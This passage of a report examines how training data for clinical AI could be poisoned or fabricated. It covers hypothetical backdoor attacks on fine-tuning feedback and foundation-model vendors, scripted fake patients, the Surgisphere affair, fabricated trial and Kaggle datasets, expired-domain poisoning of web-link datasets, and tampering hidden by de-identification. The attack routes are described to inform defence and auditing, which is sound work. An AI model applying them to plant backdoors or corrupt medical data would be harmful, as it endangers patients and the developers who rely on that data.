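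Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a language model is tampered with in a related way. Developers often ask people to rank a model's answers and then train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. In the scenario, a hospital adapts a language model with 1,000 to 5,000 clinical examples, and an insider with access to the feedback system adds 100 to 200 biased ones. The model learns to recommend certain drugs when a patient's description contains a subtle cue. Abtahi and colleagues give the scenario a "medium" confidence rating, meaning it rests on studies in related fields.

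The biased examples would make up 2% to 20% of the total. A clinician who reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples would therefore have at least an 87% chance of seeing one. Recognising it would be harder, because doctors often disagree about drugs and a biased ranking can look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

### A poisoned model and a poisoned dataset

Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a vendor that sells a foundation model (a large general model that others adapt to their own needs) rather than a dataset. The attacker, who may be a state, a competitor or one of the vendor's own staff, plants a backdoor that survives every hospital's fine-tuning, and the vendor sells the poisoned model to 50 to 200 institutions. They expect detection to take more than a year, partly because each institution would see only its own share of the errors. The number of institutions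 is a projection, not a count of any real vendor's customers.

They also rate their confidence in this scenario as medium. The scenario rests on research into backdoors that persist through later training and on the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's product before it was sent to thousands of organisations. SolarWinds is a precedent for a compromised supplier, but not for poisoned data. Malicious software does what its author wrote on every computer that runs it, but poisoned data has an effect only if a model learns from it in the intended way.

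Abtahi and colleagues mention a poisoned "dataset vendor" only in passing, so their rating does not cover one. Much of the scenario would still apply, because customers would trust a supplier whose work they could not fully inspect, and one act of tampering would reach them all. The attacker would need less access, because changing stored scans does not require control over training.

A poisoned dataset would affect its buyers less uniformly than a poisoned model, however. Everyone who buys a poisoned model gets the same parameters and so the same backdoor. Buyers of a dataset train different models, and they may shrink the images, discard some of them, replace the labels or license only part of the collection. If 1,000 of a vendor's 100,000 scans were poisoned and a developer licensed 10,000 at random, it would receive about 100 poisoned scans. The poisoned share would still be about 1%,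 but a backdoor with a rare trigger seems to depend more on the number of poisoned scans than on their share, so the attack might fail. Mixing the full collection with clean scans from elsewhere would probably offer less protection, because it would reduce only the share.

Poisoning is harder to check for in a purchased model than in a purchased dataset, because the buyer receives only the model's numerical weights and can't look at the scans. Abtahi and colleagues suggest detecting poisoned models by running models from several vendors side by side and investigating where one disagrees with the others. They have not tested this, and it would work best when the models learned from different data, because models from two vendors that bought the same poisoned dataset might make the same mistake and agree.

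### Patients who follow a script

Abtahi and colleagues also imagine an attack that needs no access to a computer system. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits make appointments across a health system and describe symptoms from a script. In one example, they report unusual heart symptoms, play them down as stress and add a set phrase about a change of diet. An AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into a written note, records this accurately. When the health system later trains its clinical AI on these and other records, the scripted visits make up less than 0.1% of the data but cause the model to misjudge similar patients.

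Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario a "low" confidence rating, list its basis as "Novel; no precedent" and expect detection to take more than a year, if it happens at all. They estimate the cost at $50,000 to $200,000 in their table but $20,000 to $200,000 in their text, where they multiply the number of recruits by a payment of $100 to $400 each. Neither range appears to include the appointments, which would be expensive in the United States. Hundreds of people would also have to keep the secret for more than a year.

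Medical tests would limit what the recruits could train the model to do. A doctor who hears about heart symptoms will often order an electrocardiogram or a blood test, and a healthy recruit's results will usually be normal. The recruits could therefore add many records of worrying symptoms that turned out to be harmless, which might train a model to dismiss the same symptoms in someone who is ill. They would find it much harder to create convincing records of a disease they didn't have.

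If such an attack happened, tracing the data back to its source would not expose it, because the hospital, doctor, date and patient would be genuine and only the patient's story would be false. To detect it, staff would have to notice that many unrelated patients told similar stories. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy and anti-discrimination law makes this kind of comparison difficult, although they describe the obstacles as operational and not insurmountable.

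### The Surgisphere affair

In at least one well-documented case, buyers relied on patient data that nobody could verify, though the case did not involve an attack on an AI model. In spring 2020, a US company called Surgisphere supplied the data for two COVID-19 papers in leading medical journals. The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) published the first, on heart disease and blood-pressure drugs, on 1 May, with records said to come from 169 hospitals on three continents (Rubin, 2020, *Expression of Concern*). Three weeks later, The Lancet published the second, which associated the drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine with about 30% more deaths.

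The Lancet paper reported on 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals on six continents, but only Surgisphere had access to the database, according to The Scientist's *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere*. Bloomberg Law's *The Tiny Data Firm at the Center of the Hydroxychloroquine Storm* reports that the company said it connected directly to its customers' electronic records but did not name those customers. The World Health Organization nevertheless paused part of a large trial because of the paper, and the UK's drug regulator asked researchers to stop recruiting for all hydroxychloroquine trials.

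Within days, more than 100 clinicians and researchers signed an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson, Adler and colleagues, 2020), which listed ten problems that the journal's reviewers had missed or let pass. Several emerged from comparing the data with public facts. The study reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded in the period. Surgisphere replied that it had put one Asian hospital in the wrong group. If the data were correct, Surgisphere's African hospitals would have treated nearly a quarter of the continent's known cases, seen 40% of the deaths, and kept detailed electronic records of irregular heartbeats. The average dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 mg above the US recommendation, although two-thirds of the patients were in North America.

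Other problems were visible in the numbers. Patients on different continents were suspiciously alike, and some of the margins of error were too narrow for the number of deaths. Watson and colleagues also objected that the paper did not name any of the hospitals or countries that had contributed data.

A colleague of Watson's made the simplest check by contacting the big hospitals in Australia. None had heard of Surgisphere or given it any data, Watson said in an interview carried by Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*. The Lancet at first published a correction, but Watson said in The BMJ's *Covid-19* that it dealt with only one of the ten concerns.

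Specialists in health records would have been suspicious for other reasons. Kohane, Aronow and colleagues (2021) note in *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data* that both papers claimed to have obtained 100% of the record data, whereas a credible study lists exactly which tests or codes it used. A single blood test can have dozens of local codes at one hospital, and someone who knows that hospital has to translate them into a common form. Kohane and colleagues would therefore expect a study of many hospitals to have dozens of authors, but the Lancet paper had four. An AI developer could similarly ask a vendor who translated each hospital's codes and how.

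Three of the four authors then commissioned an independent review. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report, saying this would breach confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors asked the journal to retract the paper (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). At almost the same time, *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) requested that the NEJM paper be retracted because not all of its authors had had access to the raw data and no outside auditor could examine it. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, an April 2020 preprint that reported far fewer deaths among patients who took the drug ivermectin had also used the Surgisphere database.

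The retractions establish that nobody could verify the records, but not what the database contained. The most relevant part for AI developers is that confidentiality stopped the review, even though the authors knew about the problem, had hired experts and had the company's consent to an investigation. The errors that raised the alarm were also very large, including an impossible number of deaths. A vendor that mixed 250 altered scans in with genuine ones would not produce errors like that. Surgisphere's results also appeared in a journal that thousands of doctors read, while often only the developer's own staff examine a private training set.

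The Lancet's editors announced new rules in *Learning from a retraction* (2020). More than one author must now be able to see and verify the data, and at least one reviewer must be competent to judge the dataset, according to The Daily Beast's *Lancet Medical Journal Changes Editorial Rules After Botched Hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 Study*. Krumholz doubted that the changes were realistic. In any case, the rules would not apply to a company that buys data privately and publishes nothing.

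### False patient data from study sites

Clinical trials provide much more evidence of false data than the Surgisphere affair does, because the journal *Anaesthesia* began to ask for the records behind trial results. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them. He found false data in 67 of these (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). He judged 40 of the 153 to be fatally flawed and called them "zombies".

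The 44% is not an estimate for trials in general, because until early 2019 Carlisle requested spreadsheets only when he was already suspicious, and after that mainly from the countries that submitted the most trials. His definition of false data includes wrong calculations as well as invented data. He also stresses that the judgements are his own opinion and that his low expectations of some countries may have influenced them.

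Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value, sorted the rows in different ways and looked for repeated sequences. He could rarely tell whether a single number was false, but he could recognise copied patterns. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, he saw the copied blocks only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. By then he had edited the trial through five revisions and the journal had published it. In another trial he missed the repetitions until the fourth revision, and the authors then said that a medical student had made up the data.

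Summary figures were a poor substitute for the spreadsheets. Because a trial assigns patients to groups at random, Carlisle could calculate how likely it was that chance had produced the reported differences in average age, weight and so on. This method has exposed serious fraud, and it prompted an investigation that led to the retraction of 172 papers by one researcher, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. But of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 would have passed the test at his usual threshold. A developer who looks only at a vendor's summary table is likely to miss much of the false data too.

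Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later submissions. The journal had judged 35 of them bad enough to warrant retraction, and had patient-level data for all 35. This partly reflects where the editors were able to look, so the trials without such data were not necessarily sound. The 35 trials had slightly fewer authors, but Bramley and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them from the manuscript. A standard checklist for bias rated them "high risk" less often than trials with milder problems.

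All 35 studies took place at a single centre. It may be harder to invent data when several hospitals take part, but the difference in the number of centres could also be due to chance. One dishonest site might be harder to notice in a dataset pooled from many sites, because its patients would be a small part of the total.

These studies show that people with ordinary access at a study site sometimes fabricate patient records, and that experienced reviewers overlook the fabrications. They provide little evidence about how a careful attacker would fare. The people Carlisle caught had mostly copied and pasted data, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* points out that invented patient data can also be statistically plausible and raise no automatic warning. Kohane and colleagues expect inspection to become less reliable as software gets better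 at generating realistic records. The fabricators also wanted a publishable result and had no interest in how a model would behave. Their invented rows might teach a model false relationships or make it less accurate, but would be unlikely to create a backdoor by accident.

False trial data has already distorted pooled evidence. Several reviews that combined trials of ivermectin concluded that it reduced deaths from COVID-19, but some of the trials appear to have been partly or wholly invented, and one spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* reports that the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit once those trials were removed. The reviewers could remove the bad trials and repeat the calculation because they knew which results came from which trial. An AI developer would have to identify every record from the bad source and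 retrain the model, but can't identify those records if the vendor has mixed its sources and removed the hospital codes.

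## Copied public datasets as a point of entry

A developer who buys data has a contract with a named supplier. But many researchers, and probably some developers, download free medical datasets from websites where any registered user can publish one. Two of the best known are Kaggle, which Google owns, and Hugging Face. An attacker who uploaded altered records to such a site would have to get other people to download them, but would not have to work at a hospital or break into anyone's computer.

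### How a copy loses its history

Suppose a hospital publishes 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, with a table giving the diagnosis for each image and the patient's code, age and sex. It also supplies a licence and a list of which images are for training and which are for testing. A user who wants to try out a model downloads everything, shrinks the images, sorts them into two folders called "benign" and "malignant", and uploads the folders under a new title so that others can skip this work.

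A user's copy of a public dataset is more convenient than the original, but it contains only what a training program needs, so the patient codes, the licence and the original split are missing unless the user chose to include them. Another user may merge the copy with a different dataset and upload the result under a third title. Each uploader writes a new description, which does not have to mention the hospital the data came from.

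Losing the patient codes makes data leakage likely. Say the next developer assigns each image at random, with an 80% chance of going into the training set. If a patient has k images, the chance that a given test image has at least one companion from the same patient in the training set is

1 − 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

That comes to 80% for a patient with two images and 96% for a patient with three. A copy that merges several releases can also put one release's test images into another's training set.

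A developer who suspects tampering in a copied public dataset may be able to compare it with the original online, an option the buyer of a private dataset lacks. But the developer has to know which original to look for, and once someone has shrunk or cropped the images, no file in the copy will match its original exactly. Software that recognises near-duplicates can help match the altered images to their originals.

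### Counting the copies

In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined how 30 popular datasets circulate. They took the ten most cited in each of three categories (images, text and medicine) from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and data. Fewer than half of the ten medical datasets originally came with a licence, and only six clearly identified which patient each case came from.

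Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' main example is the ISIC archive, a collection of close-up skin images used to train models to detect melanoma. The archive's organisers ran a series of competitions between 2016 and 2020, each with a new selection of images that could overlap with earlier ones. In May 2024, the team found 27 datasets explicitly related to ISIC on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The originals take up 38 GB, and the Kaggle versions took up 2.35 TB, about 60 times as much. Several versions with around 13,000 downloads gave no original source or no licence. In some of the 640 Kaggle datasets, uploaders had cropped the images or added outlines of the lesions.

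In October 2024, the team counted Kaggle copies of other medical datasets, including these:

| Dataset | Copies on Kaggle | Size of original | Total size of copies | Copies that state a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS (brain tumours, MRI) | 383 | about 51.5 GB | 7.3 TB | 30.0% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 141 | 3.0 GB | 468.4 GB | 42.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 47 | 440.0 GB | 342.1 GB | 19.1% |
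| NIH-CXR14 (chest X-rays) | 47 | 42.0 GB | 654.6 GB | 59.6% |
| LIDC-IDRI (chest CT) | 43 | 69.0 GB | 539.7 GB | 20.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 13 | 554.2 GB | 62.1 GB | 46.2% |

The licence stated on a copied dataset can be wrong. HAM10000 has a single licence, which forbids commercial use, but its copies listed 11 types of licence. Titles were unreliable too. One dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, probably because a heart dataset and a lung dataset share the abbreviation ACDC.

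Some copied datasets were never open to the public. EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs, was available only to people who entered a 2015 Kaggle competition, and the rules barred them from sharing it elsewhere. Unofficial versions circulate anyway, according to Smut Clyde's polemical blog post about research fraud, *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (2026). A developer who downloads one may have no lawful way to get the original for comparison.

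Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score and uses it to rank search results. The score rises when uploaders fill in fields such as provenance and update frequency, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets that scored 100%. An uploader can describe the provenance as "uses internet sources" or set the update frequency to "never". Editors at PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, check each submission and can send it back if the documentation is incomplete.

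Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues expect that commercial developers of clinical AI rarely rely on open datasets alone, which would limit the damage a poisoned copy could do. The Surgisphere affair is a reason to doubt their other view, that proprietary datasets are free of these problems.

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies that applied AI to kidney disease, found that 60 of them used the same table of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. Anyone who altered a popular copy of such a table could affect many academic studies at once. However, all 60 studies classified patients' current condition rather than predicting future disease, so their models may have been some way from clinical use.

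### The stroke and diabetes tables

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for data to build clinical prediction models when he noticed that many Kaggle datasets had no stated source. He and his colleagues investigated two of these datasets, both tables of patient data, one for predicting stroke and one for predicting diabetes. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had used one or the other to develop prediction models. The studies came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

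The team checked both tables against nine data provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. The items include when, where, why and how the data were collected. Neither table met any of the nine, according to a QUT press release (2026).

The datasets had suspicious contents as well as a missing history, which alone would not make them false. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the tables contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Duplicates alone prove little, because two real patients can have identical rows if a table has only a few rounded columns. Near-complete records are harder to explain, because clinics seldom record every measurement for every patient.

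The team softened its conclusion before publication. In the February 2026 preprint, it called the data "likely to be simulated or fabricated", in a passage quoted by Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026). In the abstract published in *BMC Medicine* in June, it wrote only that nobody could verify the authenticity of the tables. Nobody has publicly identified how either table was made.

Some researchers who used the stroke table named a source for it themselves. Retraction Watch lists the claimed sources as clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers and health records from the consultancy McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on the team, concluded from these conflicting claims that most of the researchers were lying. Some may have repeated a claim they had read elsewhere. Either way, a developer who read only one of the papers would have found a plausible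 source for the data.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. A researcher who trains a model on 80% of an invented table and tests it on the rest is checking whether the model has learned the patterns the table's maker put there. The model can score very well and still be useless for real patients. Duplicated rows that appear in both the training and test sets raise the score further. Only a test on patients from another source could show whether the model works.

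There was evidence that three of the 125 models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the studies' models. The clinical evidence seems to consist of the researchers' own statements. According to Retraction Watch, one article said its model would be used at a hospital in Indonesia, another claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third said its authors were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These statements do not show how many patients the models assessed or whether any were harmed. Developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and The Medical Republic reports that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly available.

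Several researchers defended the stroke table by pointing to its popularity. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not establish where the data came from or whether it was accurate. Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues wrote in *Unlocking stroke prediction* that they needed no ethical approval because the stroke table was "a well-known secondary dataset". Their data availability statement gives the stroke table's web address but calls it the Pima Indians diabetes dataset, a different collection.

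By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables, fewer than 6% of the 125. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI, which together published 31 of the papers counted in the preprint, said in May that they were investigating or would investigate. Gibson and colleagues recommended that Kaggle remove both tables. Kaggle had already declined, saying that the tables did not break its terms of service and that synthetic data is legitimate for benchmarking and development, though not as primary evidence for medical decisions.

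The stroke table was still online, and researchers were still training models on it, when Retraction Watch returned to the subject in *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, published in or after July. A preprint from early July had justified using the table on the grounds that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure it took from Barnett's criticism of the table. As of early December 2026, the Retraction Watch article is the latest public account of the table's status.

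### Faces labelled as stroke patients

The dataset that Kaggle did remove was a folder of 1,024 photographs of faces, titled "droopy". Its description said they showed "different patients", and researchers used them to train models to recognise strokes. Barnett and Gibson found that the folder included Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, often with the same picture repeated. A reverse image search showed that many of the other faces belonged to people with Bell's palsy.

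Bell's palsy paralyses one side of the face, usually temporarily, and is unrelated to stroke. Doctors need to tell the two apart quickly because a stroke needs emergency treatment. A model trained on Bell's palsy photographs labelled "stroke" learns to confuse them.

Smut Clyde quotes the folder's uploader as saying that the pictures were "collected from google images" for an experiment in generating images, and the Kaggle page described them as educational. *Scientific Reports* nevertheless published a paper in December 2025 that used the folder to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. The journal added a warning to the paper after Retraction Watch contacted its publisher in 2026, and retracted it on 29 June. According to the retraction notice, the faces appeared identifiable, and information was missing about ethical oversight and whether the diagnoses had been confirmed. At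 least two papers published in 2026 also used the photographs.

Barnett first told Kaggle that the folder was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle left it online. He then matched four of the pictures to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several of the four appeared to show a girl whose consent covered the article but not a public dataset. The journal complained to Kaggle about the breach of copyright, and the folder was gone by July.

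The old page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it notifies the uploader when it removes a dataset, but did not answer a question about how it informs people who have used the data. A developer who had already downloaded the folder might therefore never learn that anything was wrong.

Removing a dataset also does little about copies of it. In 2019, a retired engineer uploaded 2,940 photographs of children to Kaggle, half labelled autistic, to train a model that would detect autism from a face. Dominy (2026) reports in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that the pictures came from autism-related websites, without verification, and that over 90 published papers had used them by December 2025. According to Smut Clyde, the engineer moved the collection to Google Drive after Kaggle took it down, and other users re-uploaded it to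 Kaggle and to another repository, Mendeley Data.

One of these copies had grown to 3,374 images. The 434 extra faces are about as many as the poisoned samples in some successful laboratory attacks. There is no sign that whoever added them meant harm, but someone who downloaded only the enlarged copy could not have told which faces were new or where they came from.

### The checks that an attacker would face

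No attacker is known in any of the Kaggle cases. The uploaders may have wanted recognition, since Kaggle awards rankings and badges to people who publish popular datasets. The cases are still useful evidence about security because the data passed most of the checks that deliberately poisoned data would face.

Kaggle relies on its users to report where data came from. Many researchers took a dataset's popularity as a sign of quality, and peer reviewers approved their papers even when the data had no stated origin. Review articles then cited the published models. Barnett told Retraction Watch that this has a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data.

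Many of the warning signs were easy to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that no single organisation can realistically vet public datasets in full. That is a fair defence for missing 250 altered scans among 100,000, but not for missing Rambo among the pictures in a folder of stroke patients, which someone could have noticed by scrolling through them.

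A careful attacker who altered a few hundred records in a copy of a genuine dataset would leave fewer clues. The copy would keep the missing values and natural variation of real patient data, and the attacker would have no reason to add celebrities. If the original licence allowed copying, the owner would have no grounds for a copyright complaint. The attacker could also fill in all nine provenance items, because the checklist only shows that a description exists, not that it is true.

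A forger could also invent a dataset from scratch and give it some signs of authenticity. *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* (Uddin, 2025) describes 50,000 artificial records that GPT-4o generated, modelled on the Kaggle stroke table. Uddin left some values missing so that users could practise handling them, and the dataset has a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to academic papers. Uddin labelled the records as synthetic, but a dishonest uploader could omit the label. The DOI would help later users find the same dataset, but would not show that its patients existed.

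These cases were noticed because they were unusually bad, so they cannot show how common such datasets are. Barnett's team is planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. Nearly all the known users were academics, so the cases are weak evidence of how a company would fare if it had to justify such data to a medical device regulator. Some researchers acknowledge the problem. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its 1,000 records from a public repository may be real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, and treats them only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

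### Datasets made of web links

Developers can avoid unofficial copies by going to the original source, but this offers less protection if that source provides only a list of web addresses. Very large image collections often contain only addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures. Even if the creators checked the pictures when they compiled the list, a user who downloads them two years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then.

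Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could exploit this delay. Website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy those names and put new pictures at the old addresses. The team calculated that $60 would have been enough to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a general collection of about 400 million captioned images.

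One defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture with its web address. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes, so users can discard pictures that no longer match. They will also lose pictures that a website has only resized or compressed.

The best-known medical datasets are distributed as files rather than links. The ten that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined in 2024 come from a university, a research institute or a repository, so buying an expired domain elsewhere on the web would not change them. Smaller medical collections have used links. Fitzpatrick17k, released by Groh and colleagues in 2021, is a table of labels and web addresses for skin photographs in two online dermatology atlases. To tamper with the photographs, an attacker would need control of one of those sites, which is much harder than buying any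 one of thousands of abandoned domains.

Files from a single host can still change. MIMIC-CXR has a version number and a permanent identifier, which let a developer state exactly which release a model learned from. Updates to other datasets are often informal. The LIDC-IDRI website, for example, announces errors and corrected labels in red text, and a developer who downloaded the scans earlier would have to check the site again to see them. Shared folders give users even less information about changes. The owner of a Google Drive folder like the one that held the autism photographs can replace the pictures without changing the link, so two papers that cite the same link may have used different images.

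## What de-identification alters and conceals

Even a developer who gets scans from their original source rarely receives the files the scanner made. Someone has usually de-identified them first, and de-identification software has to change every file it handles. It often removes details that would help explain why the developer's copy differs from the hospital's original.

### One X-ray, field by field

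De-identification of medical images usually follows the DICOM confidentiality profile, a part of the DICOM standard that lists hundreds of descriptive fields and assigns an action to each. The actions in DICOM (2026) include removing a field, emptying it, filling in a dummy value and replacing a unique identifier (UID) with a new one. The basic profile is strict, so options let software keep or clean fields that researchers need, such as dates, the patient's age and the scanner's identity.

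In *A DICOM dataset for evaluation of medical image de-identification*, Rutherford, Mun and colleagues (2021) added invented patient details to de-identified scans so that anyone could use them to test de-identification software. One invented patient, Billy Rogers, has a chest X-ray. The names, patient ID, date of birth and study description in this table come from their work, and the other values are illustrative.

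| Field | Before | Action in the basic profile | After, with some common options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | ROGERS^BILLY | Empty or replace | (empty) |
| Patient ID | 6774825273 | Empty or replace | P-0481 |
| Date of birth | 22 July 1943 | Empty or replace | (empty) |
| Study date | 12 September 2013 | Empty or replace (option: shift) | 3 June 2013 |
| Hospital | Treetop Medical Center | Remove, empty or replace | (removed) |
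| Study description | XR CHEST AP PORTABLE Billy Rogers | Remove (option: clean) | XR CHEST AP PORTABLE |
| Study UID | ends in 4471 | Replace | ends in 9026 |
| Device serial number | 58213 | Remove, empty or replace | (removed) |
| Manufacturer's private fields | processing settings | Remove (option: keep safe ones) | (removed) |
| "Patient identity removed" | (absent) | Add | YES |

The software has to replace UIDs consistently. The slices of a CT scan share study and series UIDs, and usually a "frame of reference" UID, which indicates that they lie in the same coordinate system. If each slice got a different new frame of reference UID, other programs could no longer reliably determine how the slices fit together. One common method is to compute each new UID from the old one, so that the same old UID always gives the same new one.

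The software should also shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. In the example, it moved the study date back by 101 days, so the date of a follow-up scan 30 days later should also move back by 101 days. The shift should differ from patient to patient, so that someone who works out one patient's shift cannot use it to recover other patients' dates.

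Private fields are harder to handle because manufacturers define them for their own use and they can contain almost anything. The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), a public repository supported by the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), has a dictionary that specifies whether to keep, hash, shift, delete or empty the value of each private field ever submitted to it. A Chinese archive, described in *OBIA* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), keeps only purely numeric private fields, because reading the manufacturers' documents took too long and some were unavailable. The two archives could therefore produce different files from the same X-ray without any mistake or tampering.

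### Text and faces in the pixels

The basic profile does not cover the picture itself. Some images, especially ultrasound scans, have the patient's name or date of birth written into the pixels. DICOM (2026) defines an option for removing this text and notes that a person may have to do or approve the removal. Software typically detects anything that resembles text, reads it, and places a filled rectangle over any text it classifies as identifying. It should leave useful text visible, such as a letter that marks the patient's left side.

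Head scans can identify a patient even without text, because software can reconstruct the face from them. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which face recognition software used photographs of 84 volunteers to match 83% of them to the correct MRI scan. With later software, the rate reached 97–98% for some types of MRI. DICOM (2026) has an option that requires recognisable features to be removed or distorted, but warns that this may be extremely burdensome.

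Some "de-facing" tools remove the face from the scan, while others fill the area with random noise. Another tool, mri_reface, replaces the face with an average one, so the scan then contains anatomy that isn't the patient's. This reduced recognition from 97–98% to 8% for MRI and from 78% to 5% for CT.

De-facing can also change measurements of parts of the image that it does not alter. When researchers measured brain volumes before and after using mri_reface, they found small but statistically significant differences, although the brain's pixels had not changed. These differences were smaller than those between two scans of the same person. One reason for them is that measurement software first aligns the whole head with a template, and the nose influences the alignment. In preliminary tests, two cruder tools caused large changes in some image features used in radiotherapy research. For some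 cancers, de-facing would remove the tumour.

### Invented names in clinical notes

A name can appear anywhere in a clinical note, so there is no fixed list of fields to check. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (Callahan, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford handles notes in a research database of more than 3.4 million patients. A program searches each note for names, places, addresses and other identifying details, then replaces what it finds with invented details of the same kind.

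A de-identification program can replace real names with made-up ones, a method called "hiding in plain sight". A note that begins "Mr Rogers, 70, came to Treetop Medical Center with a cough" might become "Mr Hughes, 70, came to Lakeside Clinic with a cough". If the program then misses a second "Rogers" further down, the reader will see two surnames but won't know which is real. If the program had blacked out the names instead, the one it missed would stand out.

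Uncertainty about which names are real protects the patient, but it also makes the note harder to check. A second surname in an ordinary record could mean that someone pasted in part of another patient's note, but in a record with invented names it could just as well be a real name that the de-identification program missed.

Programs can also replace words that are not names. Clunie and colleagues report that one tool sometimes misread "MR", for magnetic resonance, as "Mr" and treated the next word as a surname. If that word were a body part or a finding, the text would lose clinical information. Replacing it with a plausible invented surname would be worse than leaving a gap, because the replacement would hide the loss.

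### What an attacker could gain

De-identification software needs permission to read and rewrite every record that passes through it. Unlike an annotator or a hospital insider, someone who controlled this step for a pooled dataset could choose which records to alter from the whole dataset. They could also select patients by details such as address or hospital, which the software would then delete as usual before the developer received the data.

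Altering one file might be enough to corrupt scans from many hospitals. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (Michie and Doran, 2025) describes a London repository that receives images from more than 60 partners worldwide. At sites that use the repository's preferred software, the software downloads a de-identification script from the repository's server and runs it before sending any images. This is good for privacy, because identifiable data stays at the hospital and every site in a trial follows the same rules. But someone who altered the script on the server could change the descriptive fields of scans from all those sites, and developers sometimes take labels from such fields. This risk is inferred from the script's access, not from any known attack.

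The legitimate changes would help hide an attacker's. Every de-identified file has a different cryptographic hash from its original, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. A black rectangle in the corner of an X-ray looks like the work of a masking program. If rectangles appeared mostly on scans with one diagnosis, a model could learn to associate the two, whether an attacker had added the rectangles or one hospital had masked more of its images than the others.

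The basic profile also removes evidence of earlier changes. DICOM files can record the previous values of modified fields, but the software generally has to delete this record because it may contain names. It also removes any digital signatures, which de-identification would invalidate anyway. The missing fields might also have exposed a forgery. For example, a study date earlier than the scanner's manufacture date is obviously suspect, but not once the software has shifted or removed both dates. DICOM states that the profile does not address data integrity.

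De-identification also makes records hard to trace. The basic profile blanks the name and number of the study site unless the sender chooses to keep them, so a buyer who finds a suspicious scan may not know which hospital to ask. If two vendors de-identify the same scan separately, it can end up with two patient codes and two sets of UIDs. TCIA has received data in which one person appeared as two subjects for this reason. A buyer cannot match such copies by ID number, but may still be able to match them by their pixels or the patient's anatomy.

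### Faults that went unnoticed

Honest mistakes in de-identification show how easily changes can go unnoticed. Bennett, Smith and colleagues (2018) write in *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets* that researchers often rely on vendors of image archives and other software to de-identify their data, and that generally no one checks afterwards whether the process has made the data useless or changed its interpretation. They were making a general remark based on preparing submissions for TCIA, not reporting a measured rate, and practice may have improved since.

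They also describe a collection of over 1,000 subjects that had been in the archive for years. In most of its scans, faulty de-identification had given every slice its own frame of reference UID. Early users did not notice because they read only the pixels and assumed that the slices formed a volume. Users complained when more people downloaded the scans and opened them in modern software that relied on the spatial information.

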